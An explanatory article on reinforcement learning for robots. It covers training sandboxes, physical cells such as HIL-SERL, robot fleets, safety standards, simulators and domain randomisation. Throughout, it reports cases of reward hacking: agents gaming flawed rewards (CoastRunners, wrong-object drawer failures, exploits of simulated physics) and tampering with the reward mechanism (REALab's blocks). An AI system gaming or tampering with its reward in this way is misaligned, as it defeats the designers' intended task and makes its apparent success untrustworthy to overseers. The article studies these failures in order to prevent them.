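# Sandboxed Robot Training and Reward Hacking: Isolation, Scoring and Hidden Rewards

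## Robots, rewards and training sandboxes

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine acts, a scoring procedure gives the result a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to make high scores more frequent. Roboticists use it for skills that are hard to program by hand, such as inserting a pin or picking up a pair of scissors. A robot in training makes many bad moves before it makes good ones, so roboticists often train it inside a sandbox, an environment built so that the robot's actions have no effect outside it. The sandbox may be a simulator, a neural network that imitates the physical world, or a bounded workspace with a real robot in it.

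A sandbox limits the harm that a robot's bad move can do, but it does not ensure that the reward score reflects the right behaviour. Robots sometimes raise their score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. How much isolation helps against this depends on which parts of the system are isolated from each other.

### The learning loop

A robot's policy is the part that learns. It is a rule, now usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into actions. Training consists of many episodes, also called rollouts, each of which is one attempt at the task from reset to end.

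*Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a paper on improving the policies of real robots, describes an episode in the standard way. The robot and the objects around it start in some state. The policy receives an observation rather than the full state. This observation may include camera images and the robot's readings of its own position. The policy then picks an action, in this case a target pose for the gripper. The world moves to a new state, the sensors deliver a new observation, and the step yields a single number as a reward, which here is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 otherwise. Success also ends the episode.

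The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a success at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and a success at step 100 about 0.37, so the algorithm favours the faster robot. The formula includes nothing else about the behaviour, so two policies that earn the same rewards at the same steps are equally good for training purposes, however different they look.

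In *PAKT* (2026), the reward shapes the robot's policy through training updates, but the policy does not observe it when choosing an action. The robot trains on a mixture of demonstrations and its own attempts. A second network, the critic, learns from these records to estimate how much reward will follow a given action, and the algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The policy observes two wrist-camera images and the gripper's position, orientation and velocity.

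Training also requires a way to produce the reward. This can be easy in a simulator, because the program already holds the position of every object and can check whether a drawer is open. A physical setup has no such record, so the reward has to come from another source. *VE2VF* (2026), which trains real robot arms on tasks that involve contact, uses a classifier, a learned model that outputs yes or no for whether the robot has completed the task. Other teams use a sensor, a person's judgment, or a reward model, which is a learned model that scores an episode, usually from camera images and the instruction.

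### What the designers want and what they measure

The true objective is what the designers want done, whether or not anything measures it. The proxy reward is the number that training uses in its place. Reinforcement learning textbooks tend to treat the two as the same because they assume that the reward specifies the task correctly. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between using a reward to evaluate how well a policy performs the intended task and using it as the feedback from which the policy learns. A designer may know what would count as success but have no way to compute it outside a simulation, in which case the robot learns from something else.

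*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as poor performance on the true reward caused by optimising an imperfect proxy, and proves that proxies immune to this are very rare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as an everyday practical problem. One of its examples is a robot that triggers a sensor without completing the task. The book advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. Such a metric is a held-out measure if nobody uses it to update policies or to choose between them.

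In the best-known case, described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players are supposed to finish the race but score points by hitting targets along the route. The agent steered into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it averaged about 20 percent more points than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding steps on the way to a goal, which can change which policy is best. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) judge in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such incidents, that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles without the lagoon. A reward that looks harmless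 in one environment can therefore be exploitable in another.

Rewarding only completion avoids the shaping problem but makes training depend entirely on whatever judges the task complete. That judge can also be wrong, and training can amplify its errors. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a simulated drawer task in which the robot can succeed or commit a "wrong-object failure" by acting on the wrong object. The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and made wrong-object failures 14.1% of the time. Both rates rose in all five training runs that took their reward from Robometer, a learned model that scores robot behaviour from images. Five further runs used the simulator's own record of task completion. They raised success at least as much but left the rate of wrong-object failures unchanged. The task, layout and optimiser were the same, so the difference came from the reward. Three runs with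 a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also raised both rates.

This result comes from one simulated task and a small number of runs. It is still a more useful example of reward hacking in robots than the boat, because the robot was also getting better at its job, and anyone watching only the success rate would have seen steady progress.

### An arm, a bin and a mug

Suppose a robot arm's job is to clear litter from a table into a bin. A scale under the bin weighs what the arm drops in, and a person watches video of the episode and judges how well the arm did. A heavy mug stands among the wrappers and paper cups, but it belongs to someone and should stay where it is.

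The true objective is to clear the litter from the table and leave everything else in place, but the scale measures only weight. Weight is a fair proxy when the table holds only litter, since more litter in the bin means more weight, and it is easy to read after every episode. The proxy fails when the mug is on the table, because binning the mug can add more weight than binning all of the wrappers. An arm trained on the scale alone would be rewarded for throwing the mug away.

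The person can see the mug go into the bin and give the episode a lower score. But a person's time is expensive, and a video shows only what the camera caught. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used a very similar example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an office-cleaning robot that should treat stray candy wrappers differently from stray cellphones. They noted that asking people whether they had lost anything would be a good check on that robot, but that its designers might have to ask infrequently.

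### Gaming and tampering

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in what the reward counts but leaves the scoring process intact. The binned mug is an example, because the scale's reading is accurate but the rule that heavier is better is wrong. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the sensors, people or computers that produce the reward. The arm would be tampering if it reached under the bin and knocked the scale out of adjustment so that it showed more weight than it carried.

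Leike and colleagues list several parts of a scoring process that are open to tampering: the feedback that trains a reward model, the observation the model uses to work out the current reward, the code that implements the reward, and the computer memory that holds the result. They distinguish tampering from gaming because the two need different fixes. A designer has to make the reward more accurate to prevent gaming, but that would not help if the robot can bypass the reward, so tampering may call for stronger protection of the hardware, software and feedback.

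Tampering is rare in ordinary simulations because the simulator passes the reward to the learning algorithm through a channel that the agent cannot touch. REALab, a platform that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind, deliberately removes that protection. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in the agent's simulated room, where the agent can push them or pick them up. The designers wanted the agent to collect apples, but an agent trained on the immediate reward ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. The theory predicted this, since moving the blocks changed the reward reading far more than collecting an apple could. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning will produce tampering when tampering is easy and yields a large reward, but it doesn't show how often real robots get such an opportunity.

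The boundary between gaming and tampering is fuzzy, and papers draw it in different places. Kumar and colleagues concede that tampering "can be tricky to define precisely". Their platform can measure how far a stored reward drifts from its original value, but they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that tampers from one that fails to keep the equipment in working order. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) first exclude gaming from their definition of tampering, but later describe tampering with the reward function's input, for example by putting a picture in front of the camera, as a specific type of gaming. Dharna and colleagues instead distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments, and say that one StarCraft II exploit would have fallen into a different category if the researchers had chosen a different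 fix.

The litter arm can also produce a borderline case by resting its weight on the rim of the bin. This resembles gaming, because the scale is undamaged and correctly registers the force on it. Under the test that Everitt and colleagues propose, however, it is tampering with the input, because the arm has pushed the relation between the reading and the bin's contents outside its intended range. For an engineer, knowing which repairs would stop the behaviour matters more than naming it, and either sort would work here. The designers could change what the reward counts by weighing the bin only after the arm has withdrawn, or they could shield the bin so that the arm can drop things in without touching it.

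### Three things that sandboxing can separate

People use "sandboxing" for at least three arrangements, which address different failures. They are easy to confuse because a single training set-up may include all of them.

One arrangement is meant to prevent damage by keeping the robot's actions from affecting the outside world. A simulator does this completely. Leike and colleagues observe that the worst outcome in simulation is having to restart the program, whereas a physical robot could break its own hardware or injure someone nearby. With real hardware, the sandbox is a physical cell, a bounded workspace with limits on motion and force. *VE2VF* implements one element of this in software by clipping every commanded movement so that the arm stays inside a fixed region. A cell around the litter arm protects the people in the room, but it doesn't stop the arm from putting the mug in the bin,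 because both are inside the cell.

Another arrangement is meant to prevent tampering by keeping the scoring equipment out of the robot's reach. Amodei and colleagues suggested using ideas from computer security to isolate an agent from its reward signal. Kumar and colleagues note that real robots often work in an area physically separate from the machines that calculate rewards and run the learning algorithm. *ENPIRE* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents, which are AI programs that write and revise code, in this case to improve the policies of real robots. The agents access the robot's environment and reward through interfaces they cannot modify.

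A computer is easier to put out of a robot's reach than a sensor is. Kumar and colleagues warn that accidental tampering becomes hard to avoid when the feedback mechanism is made of things the agent has to handle to do the task. The litter arm, for example, has to reach the bin, which sits on the scale. Even perfect protection of the scale would not solve the mug problem, because that exploit works when the scale reads accurately.

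The remaining arrangement is a hidden reward, which updates the policy while its value, its rule or the reasons behind it are left out of what the policy observes. Amodei and colleagues proposed a strong version, "adversarial blinding", which would use training techniques to stop an agent from understanding how its reward is generated. They presented the idea as preliminary and reported no test of it. Hiding the reward could address exploits, whether gaming or tampering, that depend on the policy having information about its scorer. For instance, a policy that receives the scale's live reading could use it to find out which objects are heavy.

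Hiding the reward in a weak sense is already routine, as the list of observations in *PAKT* illustrates. In practice, hiding a reward is also separate from protecting it. *ENPIRE*'s coding agents cannot alter the interface to the reward, but they receive feedback signals and debugging information through it. If a litter arm gets no reading from the scale but can reach the scale with its gripper, its reward is hidden but unprotected. The weight of the mug still enters the update, whatever the designers hide from that arm.

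## Physical training cells

A physical cell lets a real robot make mistakes where they do little harm. HIL-SERL, a training system from the University of California, Berkeley, is a well-documented example. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes using it to teach robot arms to assemble a computer motherboard, put together an IKEA shelf and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. One of the simpler tasks, pushing a memory card into its slot on the motherboard, is easy to follow through an episode.

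### One episode, step by step

Each episode begins with a reset, which returns the arm and objects to a state from which the robot can try again. In the memory card insertion task, a script drives the arm back and varies its starting position over a range of 4 cm in each horizontal direction. In other tasks, a person puts things back by hand. Resets take time and labour, and they can change the task. Luo and colleagues count the card as inserted when it is fully in the slot but has not triggered the lock, so that it is easy to pull out for the next attempt. Someone who wants the card locked in place has to add a downward push after the policy finishes. *SERL* (2024), the forerunner of HIL-SERL, offers a way to save the labour of resetting by training a second policy to undo the work of the first.

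Once the attempt is under way, the policy issues a movement command ten times a second. Some cells, like the one in *VE2VF*, clip each command to keep the robot inside a box-shaped region. This protects whatever is around the workspace, but the robot cannot learn to do anything outside the box, even when the task requires it. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained arms to pick objects out of bins and imposed hard bounds so that the arms would not hit their surroundings. Small round objects sometimes rolled into the corners of the bin, and in many of those cases the bounds made a successful grasp impossible, so the attempt scored zero.

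The arm's speed also needs a limit. In HIL-SERL, the policy's outputs range from −1 to 1 and represent velocities for most tasks, so the designers set the top speed by choosing how to scale these outputs. A slower arm gives a person more time to react but completes fewer attempts per hour.

An arm can stay inside its box, move slowly and still crush what it is holding. HIL-SERL deals with this through compliant control, which makes the arm give way under resistance. A low-level controller runs 1,000 times a second and treats the gripper as if a spring and a damper connected it to the commanded position. The force from that connection is

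F = k_p·e + k_d·ė

where e is the gap between where the gripper is and where the policy has told it to be, ė is how fast the gap is changing, k_p is the stiffness of the spring and k_d the strength of the damper. (The full controller adds a term for any force commanded directly and one that corrects for the arm's own motion.) If the policy commands a position on the far side of the motherboard, the gap is large and the spring drives the card into the board. A softer spring would reduce the force but would also make the arm less accurate. Luo and colleagues instead cap the gap at a small distance Δ, so that the force can never exceed

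k_p·Δ + 2·k_d·Δ·f

where f is the frequency of the controller. The second part covers the worst case, in which the gap swings from one extreme to the other between two ticks. To take invented numbers, a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a cap of 1 cm would hold the spring's part to 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water.

The cap protects the arm and the parts, even when the policy tries random movements early in training. But some skills need sharp accelerations, so for Jenga whipping and flipping an object in a pan, the team replaced this controller with one that lets the policy command forces and torques directly.

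In HIL-SERL, a person watches throughout training and can take over with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional joystick. The operator steps in when the arm is stuck or heading for a state it cannot recover from, and the operator's actions replace the policy's for some number of steps. The system keeps one store of data for human demonstrations and another for the robot's own experience, and each training batch draws equally from both. The operator's corrections go into both stores, while the policy's own steps go only into the second.

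Takeovers can also distort the learning. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering the robot through long stretches that end in success, because the critic then overestimates how much reward to expect, and training can become unstable. The critic probably overestimates because, in the records, success follows from positions where the policy alone would have failed. They advise making short, specific corrections and letting the robot explore in between.

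A classifier classifies the camera images by whether the card is inserted, and its output sets the reward. The script then moves the arm back, and the next episode starts.

### HIL-SERL's classifier and results

To build the classifier for a task, an operator drives the arm by hand and clicks a button when the task is complete. The system labels images of the completed task as successes and the rest as failures. The operator typically collects about 200 successes and 1,000 failures, which takes around five minutes. For some tasks, the team also recorded false positives (failures the classifier had accepted) and false negatives, and added them to the training data with the correct labels.

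The finished classifiers were between 95% and 99% accurate, depending on the task. These figures are less reassuring than they seem, because on data with five failures for every success, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time. The classifier also labels each moment separately, and most episodes can run to 100 steps or more, so there are many chances for a false positive in one attempt. The paper reports overall accuracy but no separate false-positive rate. Adding known errors to the training data fixes only the errors that somebody has noticed.

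The team chained the four motherboard policies together, with scripted movements between them, and the computer booted. This result comes from a single demonstration, but it does not depend on the classifier, and a motherboard that boots is much better evidence of correct assembly than a classifier's output.

Training on most tasks started from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the takeovers became rarer as the policy improved. The trained policies, running without help, then succeeded in all 100 trials of each task in the table below and in all 10 attempts at the whole shelf. The comparison method for most tasks was HG-DAgger, which also uses human takeovers but trains the policy to copy the human's actions rather than to earn reward. It had the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. For the two fast tasks, where takeovers are impractical, the comparison was plain imitation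 of demonstrations.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Imitation success (%) | HIL-SERL success (%) | Range of arm's starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 1.5 | 29 | 100 | 4 cm |
| Solid-state drive assembly | 1 | 79 | 100 | 2 cm |
| USB grasp and insertion | 2.5 | 26 | 100 | 2 cm |
| Cable clipping | 1.25 | 95 | 100 | 4 cm |
| Shelf, side panel 1 | 2 | 77 | 100 | 8 cm |
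| Shelf, side panel 2 | 1.75 | 79 | 100 | 8 cm |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35 | 100 | 3 cm |
| Car dashboard assembly | 2 | 41 | 100 | 2 cm |
| Object handover | 2.5 | 79 | 100 | none |
| Timing belt assembly | 6 | 2 | 100 | 2 cm |
| Jenga whipping | 1.25 | 8 | 100 | none |
| Object flipping | 1 | 46 | 100 | none |

Imitation averaged 49.7%. The reinforcement-learned policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation, as expected with a discount factor that rewards earlier success more.

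Luo and colleagues removed parts of the system to test their importance on the memory card, dashboard and object-flipping tasks. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the policies never succeeded at any task. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, they succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card, never on the dashboard and always on flipping. Takeovers therefore seem to matter most when the arm has to react to contact. Three other methods that combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning all did best on flipping, and none exceeded 18% on the dashboard. Residual RL, which learns corrections to an imitation policy, scored 97% on flipping and 0% on the other two tasks. IBRL, the best of the other methods, averaged 57%.

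Even with a hundred successes in a hundred trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. The team that built HIL-SERL also ran the comparisons. Other groups have since used the system as a baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, adapts it to a different make of arm and compares it with a newer method that also starts from 20 demonstrations and uses SpaceMouse corrections.

### From one arm to a fleet

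QT-Opt is the older example of training on many robots at once. Kalashnikov and colleagues ran seven arms, each with its own bin and over-the-shoulder camera, and collected about 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours over four months. A scripted routine that succeeded 15–30% of the time collected the first data, because random movements would almost never have earned a reward. The learned policy took over collection once its success rate reached 50%. After a further 28,000 attempts with the policy in training, it successfully grasped previously unseen objects 96% of the time.

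The arms could run unattended at night and at weekends because each attempt was scored and reset automatically. At the end of an attempt, the arm moved out of view, a camera photographed the bin, the arm dropped whatever it was holding, and the camera took a second picture. If the two pictures differed by more than a set amount, something had fallen into the bin and the grasp counted as a success. The drop also returned the object to the bin for the next attempt. However, three of the 28 failures recorded for the best policy were really successes, and the check was probably less reliable with small objects, which change few pixels.

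Few tasks reset themselves like this. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a much larger fleet of two-armed AgiBot G2 robots. As many as 96 of them trained together on one task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box and closing it. People reset every scene and labelled every episode as a success or a failure. An attempt lasted two to three minutes, but each robot produced a labelled episode only about every four minutes. Resets and labelling presumably account for much of the difference. The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour's break for lunch, or about 660 robot-hours in one day before subtracting pauses and faults. QT-Opt took four months to collect 800 robot-hours.

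Packing success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in 120 trials on two robots that had not collected any of the data. The final policies succeeded between 93.3% and 99.2% of the time across all five tasks, though the four tasks other than packing used smaller fleets. Across the fleet, a robot developed a fault every 22 minutes on average, but the system restarted each faulty robot separately, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

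The fleet's policy learns to copy actions from successful episodes, with extra weight on moments that resemble the run-up to a failure. The method has no critic and is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Because the policy copies episodes labelled successful, a wrong label can still teach it a wrong behaviour. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) is a closer successor to QT-Opt. It trains a single policy by reinforcement learning on 16 two-armed robots, with human takeovers, and reports an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks.

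### Safety standards and outside networks

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the installation around it, including the cell. According to Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), Part 2 sets requirements for designing, commissioning, operating, maintaining and disposing of a cell, and for combining the robot with other machines. The Robot Report describes its core as methods of protecting the people around the robot, with an emphasis on risk assessment. Cell builders have to work out who could get hurt and how, then choose suitable protection.

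Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, written by a participant in the revision, explains that the new edition directly covers the workpieces, the intended use and the safeguarding, which readers of the 2011 edition had to infer from its rules on robot systems. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the old edition. As quoted by IDEC, a maker of automation equipment, the standard also defines a collaborative task as one in which robot and operator are "within the same safeguarded space". A person who reaches into a cell to reset the scene while the robot's sequence is still running seems to fit this definition. Non-industrial robots are outside the standard's scope, but its principles can be useful for them too, according to ANSI, the American standards body.

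This edition covers cybersecurity for the first time, but only where it affects the robot's safety. WSPS's *Safety Connection*, a briefing from a Canadian safety association, lists threat assessments among the main changes. This matters for a training cell because an intruder who could send commands to the arm or switch off its force limits would bypass the enclosure's protection without physical access to the cell.

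The most direct protection is to put the controller, cameras and training computer on a local network with no outside connection. HIL-SERL's design would allow this, since all its training computation runs on a single graphics card beside the robot. The 96-robot fleet could not work this way because its robots send camera images to cloud servers and wait for the servers to return actions, over a link that also carries the training data. This connection gives the fleet's designers more computing power and pooled experience, but they have to secure it.

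### What a tidy cell leaves out

Roboticists keep cells orderly so that resets are quick and nothing unexpected gets in the arm's way. As a result, the policy meets very little variety. In HIL-SERL, the arm's starting position varied by at most 8 cm, and in three tasks it did not vary at all. The camera images were small crops around the work area. Luo and colleagues disturbed their trained policies by moving the motherboard during an insertion and forcing grippers open, and the arms recovered. But they present these tests as illustrations, without success rates, and say they did not vary conditions extensively or test the method in unstructured surroundings. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) similarly criticizes human-in-the-loop systems of this kind for not explicitly considering visual robustness.

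The fleet results suggest that training on narrow experience can harm a policy. The robots learned from human corrections before they learned from their own successes. In the correction stage, training on one robot could leave the policy worse than before on the three harder tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Even in the later stage, training with eight robots lowered success on two tasks, and the gains came with larger fleets.

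Designers can add variety to the training conditions. Kalashnikov and colleagues swapped the objects in the bins every four hours during working hours, and randomly cropped the camera images so that the policy could not rely on the camera's exact position. Adding variety makes training longer, and designers can only add the variations they think of.

A tidy cell can also hide a flaw in the reward. Suppose the litter-clearing arm trains at a table that only ever holds litter. The reward from the scale matches the true objective in every episode, so no amount of data from that cell would reveal the problem, and the arm would first encounter a mug outside the cell. Putting a mug on the training table would expose the flaw, but the scale alone would still reward the arm for throwing the mug away.

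The cell's limits on position, speed and force would not prevent that, because they only restrict how the arm moves. The arm can pick up the mug gently, carry it slowly and lower it into a bin well inside the workspace box. Similarly, if a memory card rests crookedly in its slot but looks fully inserted from the wrist cameras, and the classifier accepts it, the policy learns to leave cards crooked while keeping the force under its cap.

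The human operator is the exception, because a person can take over for any reason, such as the arm picking up someone's mug. That protection lasts only as long as the person keeps stepping in. In HIL-SERL, the rate of takeovers fell to zero as the success rate rose, and the classifier supplied the training signal for nearly every task.

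## Simulators and learned world models

The fleet of 96 robots took most of a working day to log about 660 robot-hours. Four thousand simulated robots moving at the same speed would log the same number in ten minutes, and nobody would have to reset a scene or repair a gripper. But simulated physics is an approximation, and a policy can earn reward by exploiting the simulator's errors.

### The simulator as a sandbox

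A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every joint and object in a scene. It updates them in small time steps, calculating the forces from motors, gravity and contact at each step. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its robot-training software, describes how a designer builds one scene, which the software copies thousands of times and runs in parallel on a graphics processor. The software stores the state of every copy in large arrays that the training code can read and overwrite. NVIDIA's earlier simulator, Isaac Gym, cut training times from days to hours this way. According to *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026), researchers have since used these tools to run thousands of simulated soccer games in parallel and to teach wheeled robots controlled drifting.

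Resetting a simulation takes almost no effort, because the program only has to overwrite the old positions with new ones. The reward can also be computed from exact object states, whereas HIL-SERL needed a classifier. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for two balancing machines. They computed the reward from exact states when they tested in simulation, but had to use sensor readings on the physical machines. Exact states would not stop a simulated litter arm from earning more for the mug.

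Contact is the hardest part to simulate. Real surfaces bend, slip and wear, and a simulator replaces this behavior with simplified rules and a few parameters, such as a friction coefficient. Different simulators use different rules. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, trained policies to balance a ball on a plate in one physics engine and tested them in another. They matched the settings as closely as they could, but the policies still did worse in the second engine. The two engines handled some parameters, including friction, differently, so at least one must have modeled a real ball inaccurately.

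Adding detail to a simulator does not always help. In *Reticulating Splines*, a set of notes for a graduate seminar on control, Ben Recht cites work on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car did as well as a more accurate one. He argues that a simulator has to be right in particular places, and that engineers usually can't know in advance which ones.

### Exploits of simulated physics

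Several of the incidents that Dharna and colleagues collected happened in physics simulators. In one, Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. Both teams could move blocks, ramps and walls, and the hiders had a head start.

The first version of Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek playground had no boundary, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping out of the seekers' sight. The researchers fixed this by enclosing the playground and adding a penalty for going too far outside it.

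The agents then found errors in the physics. The seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. This "surfing" worked because the simulation let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at a precise angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues describe no fix for either trick.

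Surfing and the vanishing ramp depend on things that cannot happen outside the simulator, but a real robot could run away with a wall if it had an open field.

A humanoid robot provides a case in between. Simulated humanoids usually learn to walk under a rule that ends the episode when the torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues removed the rule to collect as many gaits as possible. Their algorithm rewarded new behaviour and sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed a gait with no foot contact was impossible, but the robot fell over at once and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The usual height rule would have ended the episode. The account includes no fix, and the team may not have wanted one, since it was looking for unusual gaits. Whether a physical humanoid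 could move this way would depend on how easily its hips slid along a real floor.

### Simulation optimisation bias

A simulator can mislead even when its code has no bugs, because its settings are partly guesses. Suppose a team doesn't know how slippery the real table is. It can sample several plausible friction values, build a simulator for each and look for the policy with the best average score. That score tends to be too high. Muratore and his co-authors call this excess "simulation optimisation bias".

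Write J(π, ξ) for the expected sum of rewards that policy π earns in a simulator with settings ξ. Let A(π) be the average of J(π, ξ) over all plausible settings. The team cannot try them all, so it samples n of them and uses

Aₙ(π) = [J(π, ξ₁) + … + J(π, ξₙ)] / n

For a policy chosen before the sampling, Aₙ(π) is too high about as much as it is too low, and its expected value is exactly A(π). But training chooses the policy afterwards, by looking for the highest Aₙ. Let π* be the policy with the highest A, the one that is truly best on average. Whatever settings the team samples, the winning score is at least as high as the score of π* on the same settings:

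max Aₙ(π) ≥ Aₙ(π*)

Taking the expected value of both sides over all the samples the team might have drawn gives

E[max Aₙ(π)] ≥ E[Aₙ(π*)] = A(π*) = max A(π)

The 2019 paper defines the bias as the left-hand side of the inequality minus the right-hand side, so it is never negative. The bias arises because the winning policy suits the particular simulators in the sample, and part of its score comes from that luck. The 2018 paper, which brought the term into robotics, derives the same inequality but uses the term for a related quantity, the amount by which the chosen policy falls short of the best one. The 2019 paper calls that shortfall the optimality gap.

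The bias cannot grow as the number of simulators, n, rises. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of the n + 1 smaller averages that each leave out one simulator. A single policy can't achieve a higher mean than the best policies chosen separately for each smaller average. The expected best score with n + 1 simulators is therefore no higher than with n.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. A robot arm has to slide a cup to a target on a table. Half of all tables are sticky and half slippery. A hard push scores 10 on sticky tables and 0 on slippery ones, and a soft push does the reverse. Guiding the cup slowly scores 6 on both. Each push averages 5 over all tables, so guiding has the highest true average, at 6.

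A team that samples one table always finds a policy that scores 10. With two tables, there is a 50% chance that both are of the same kind, in which case the best score is again 10. Otherwise, guiding is the best policy and scores 6, so the expected best score is 8.

| Simulators sampled (n) | Expected best score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 6.48 | 0.48 |
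| 100 | 6.01 | 0.01 |

With one table, the team also picks the wrong policy. It expects 10 points but averages 5. Of the 5-point shortfall, 4 points are the bias and 1 is the optimality gap.

Muratore and colleagues' own example in the 2019 paper is a catapult that stands on either Mars or Venus and whose spring must be set for the lowest possible shot. After 30 samples, the bias was still about 0.9 metres.

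All of this assumes that the real world is a draw from the same distribution as the simulators. An error that every simulator shares does not shrink as n grows. If a team sampled ten thousand friction values in the hide-and-seek playground, agents could still push themselves along in mid-air in every one. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 paper that even switching to a different physics engine breaks the assumption.

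### Domain randomisation and its cost

The usual response is domain randomisation. During training, designers vary the simulator's settings, including masses, sizes, friction and the delay between a command and the movement. The policy has to work across all of these settings, so it gains little from a trick that works at only one.

The 2019 experiments tested randomisation on two physical machines. One tilts a plate to bring a ball to the centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained only at the manufacturer's published values solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained with randomisation transferred to hardware in most cases without further training. Each policy had 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole, so the difference is hard to attribute to chance,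 although both tasks are much simpler than handling objects.

Randomisation takes more computing, especially if the team wants to know when to stop training. SPOTA, the method in these papers, trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators and then trains several reference policies on fresh sets. If the candidate does much worse than a reference policy in that reference policy's simulators, the candidate has overfitted, and SPOTA starts again with more simulators. With four reference policies and sets of equal size, only a fifth of the simulated experience goes into training the policy the robot will use.

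Randomised policies can also be too cautious. In the cup example, guiding is the best choice for a team that knows nothing about its table, but a team that measured the table could score 10 instead of 6. Muratore and colleagues observed a similar trade-off in EPOpt, a method that concentrates on the sampled simulators where the policy does worst. Its policies did better in difficult conditions, such as low friction, and worse in ordinary ones.

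Someone also has to choose the ranges. Recht asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients would even be. One option is to adjust the ranges using results from the real robot, as *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) does. This makes the simulator more relevant, but it requires some of the physical trials that simulation was supposed to replace.

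Another way is to have a second learning system search for hard settings, but this creates a new reward to exploit. PAIRED, a method that Dharna and colleagues describe, trains two policies, a protagonist and an antagonist, along with an adversary that controls the conditions. The adversary and the antagonist earn more reward the further the antagonist outscores the protagonist. This is meant to produce conditions that are hard for the protagonist but not impossible. When Dennis and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot, the adversary could change a joint's resistance during an episode. It appeared to tell the two policies apart and made the joint harder to move for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap in their scores, and training failed. The team did not fully work out how the adversary distinguished between the policies, and the account gives no fix.

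Some theory supports ordinary randomisation. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) compares the ideal randomised policy with the best policy for the real environment. It proves that, if the set of simulators is finite or smooth enough, the average reward lost per step becomes negligible in long tasks. But the theorem measures loss in reward, so it doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour when the reward is wrong.

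### What hardware filters out

In sim-to-real transfer, a policy is trained in simulation and then run on a physical robot. Exploits that depend on false physics, such as surfing on a box by pushing against nothing, stop working on the real robot. Exploits of the reward can still work, because moving to hardware doesn't correct a flawed reward. The litter arm can throw away a real mug as easily as a simulated one, and in a drawer experiment covered under automated scoring, a reward exploit did carry over to a physical robot.

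Dharna and colleagues recount a fusion experiment in which an unwanted solution worked on real equipment. A reinforcement-learned controller had to hold plasma steady inside a tokamak, a reactor that confines plasma with magnetic coils. It succeeded, but partly by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the team not to do it again, so the team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. The solution relied on real physics and kept the plasma stable, and its only flaw was the mechanical strain, which the reward did not account for.

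The filter can also be expensive. Muratore and his co-authors warn that a policy built on modelling errors may damage the robot when it first runs on hardware. Engineers correct only the failures they notice, because the usual routine, as Recht describes it, is to deploy a policy, see what goes wrong, add code to the simulator and try again.

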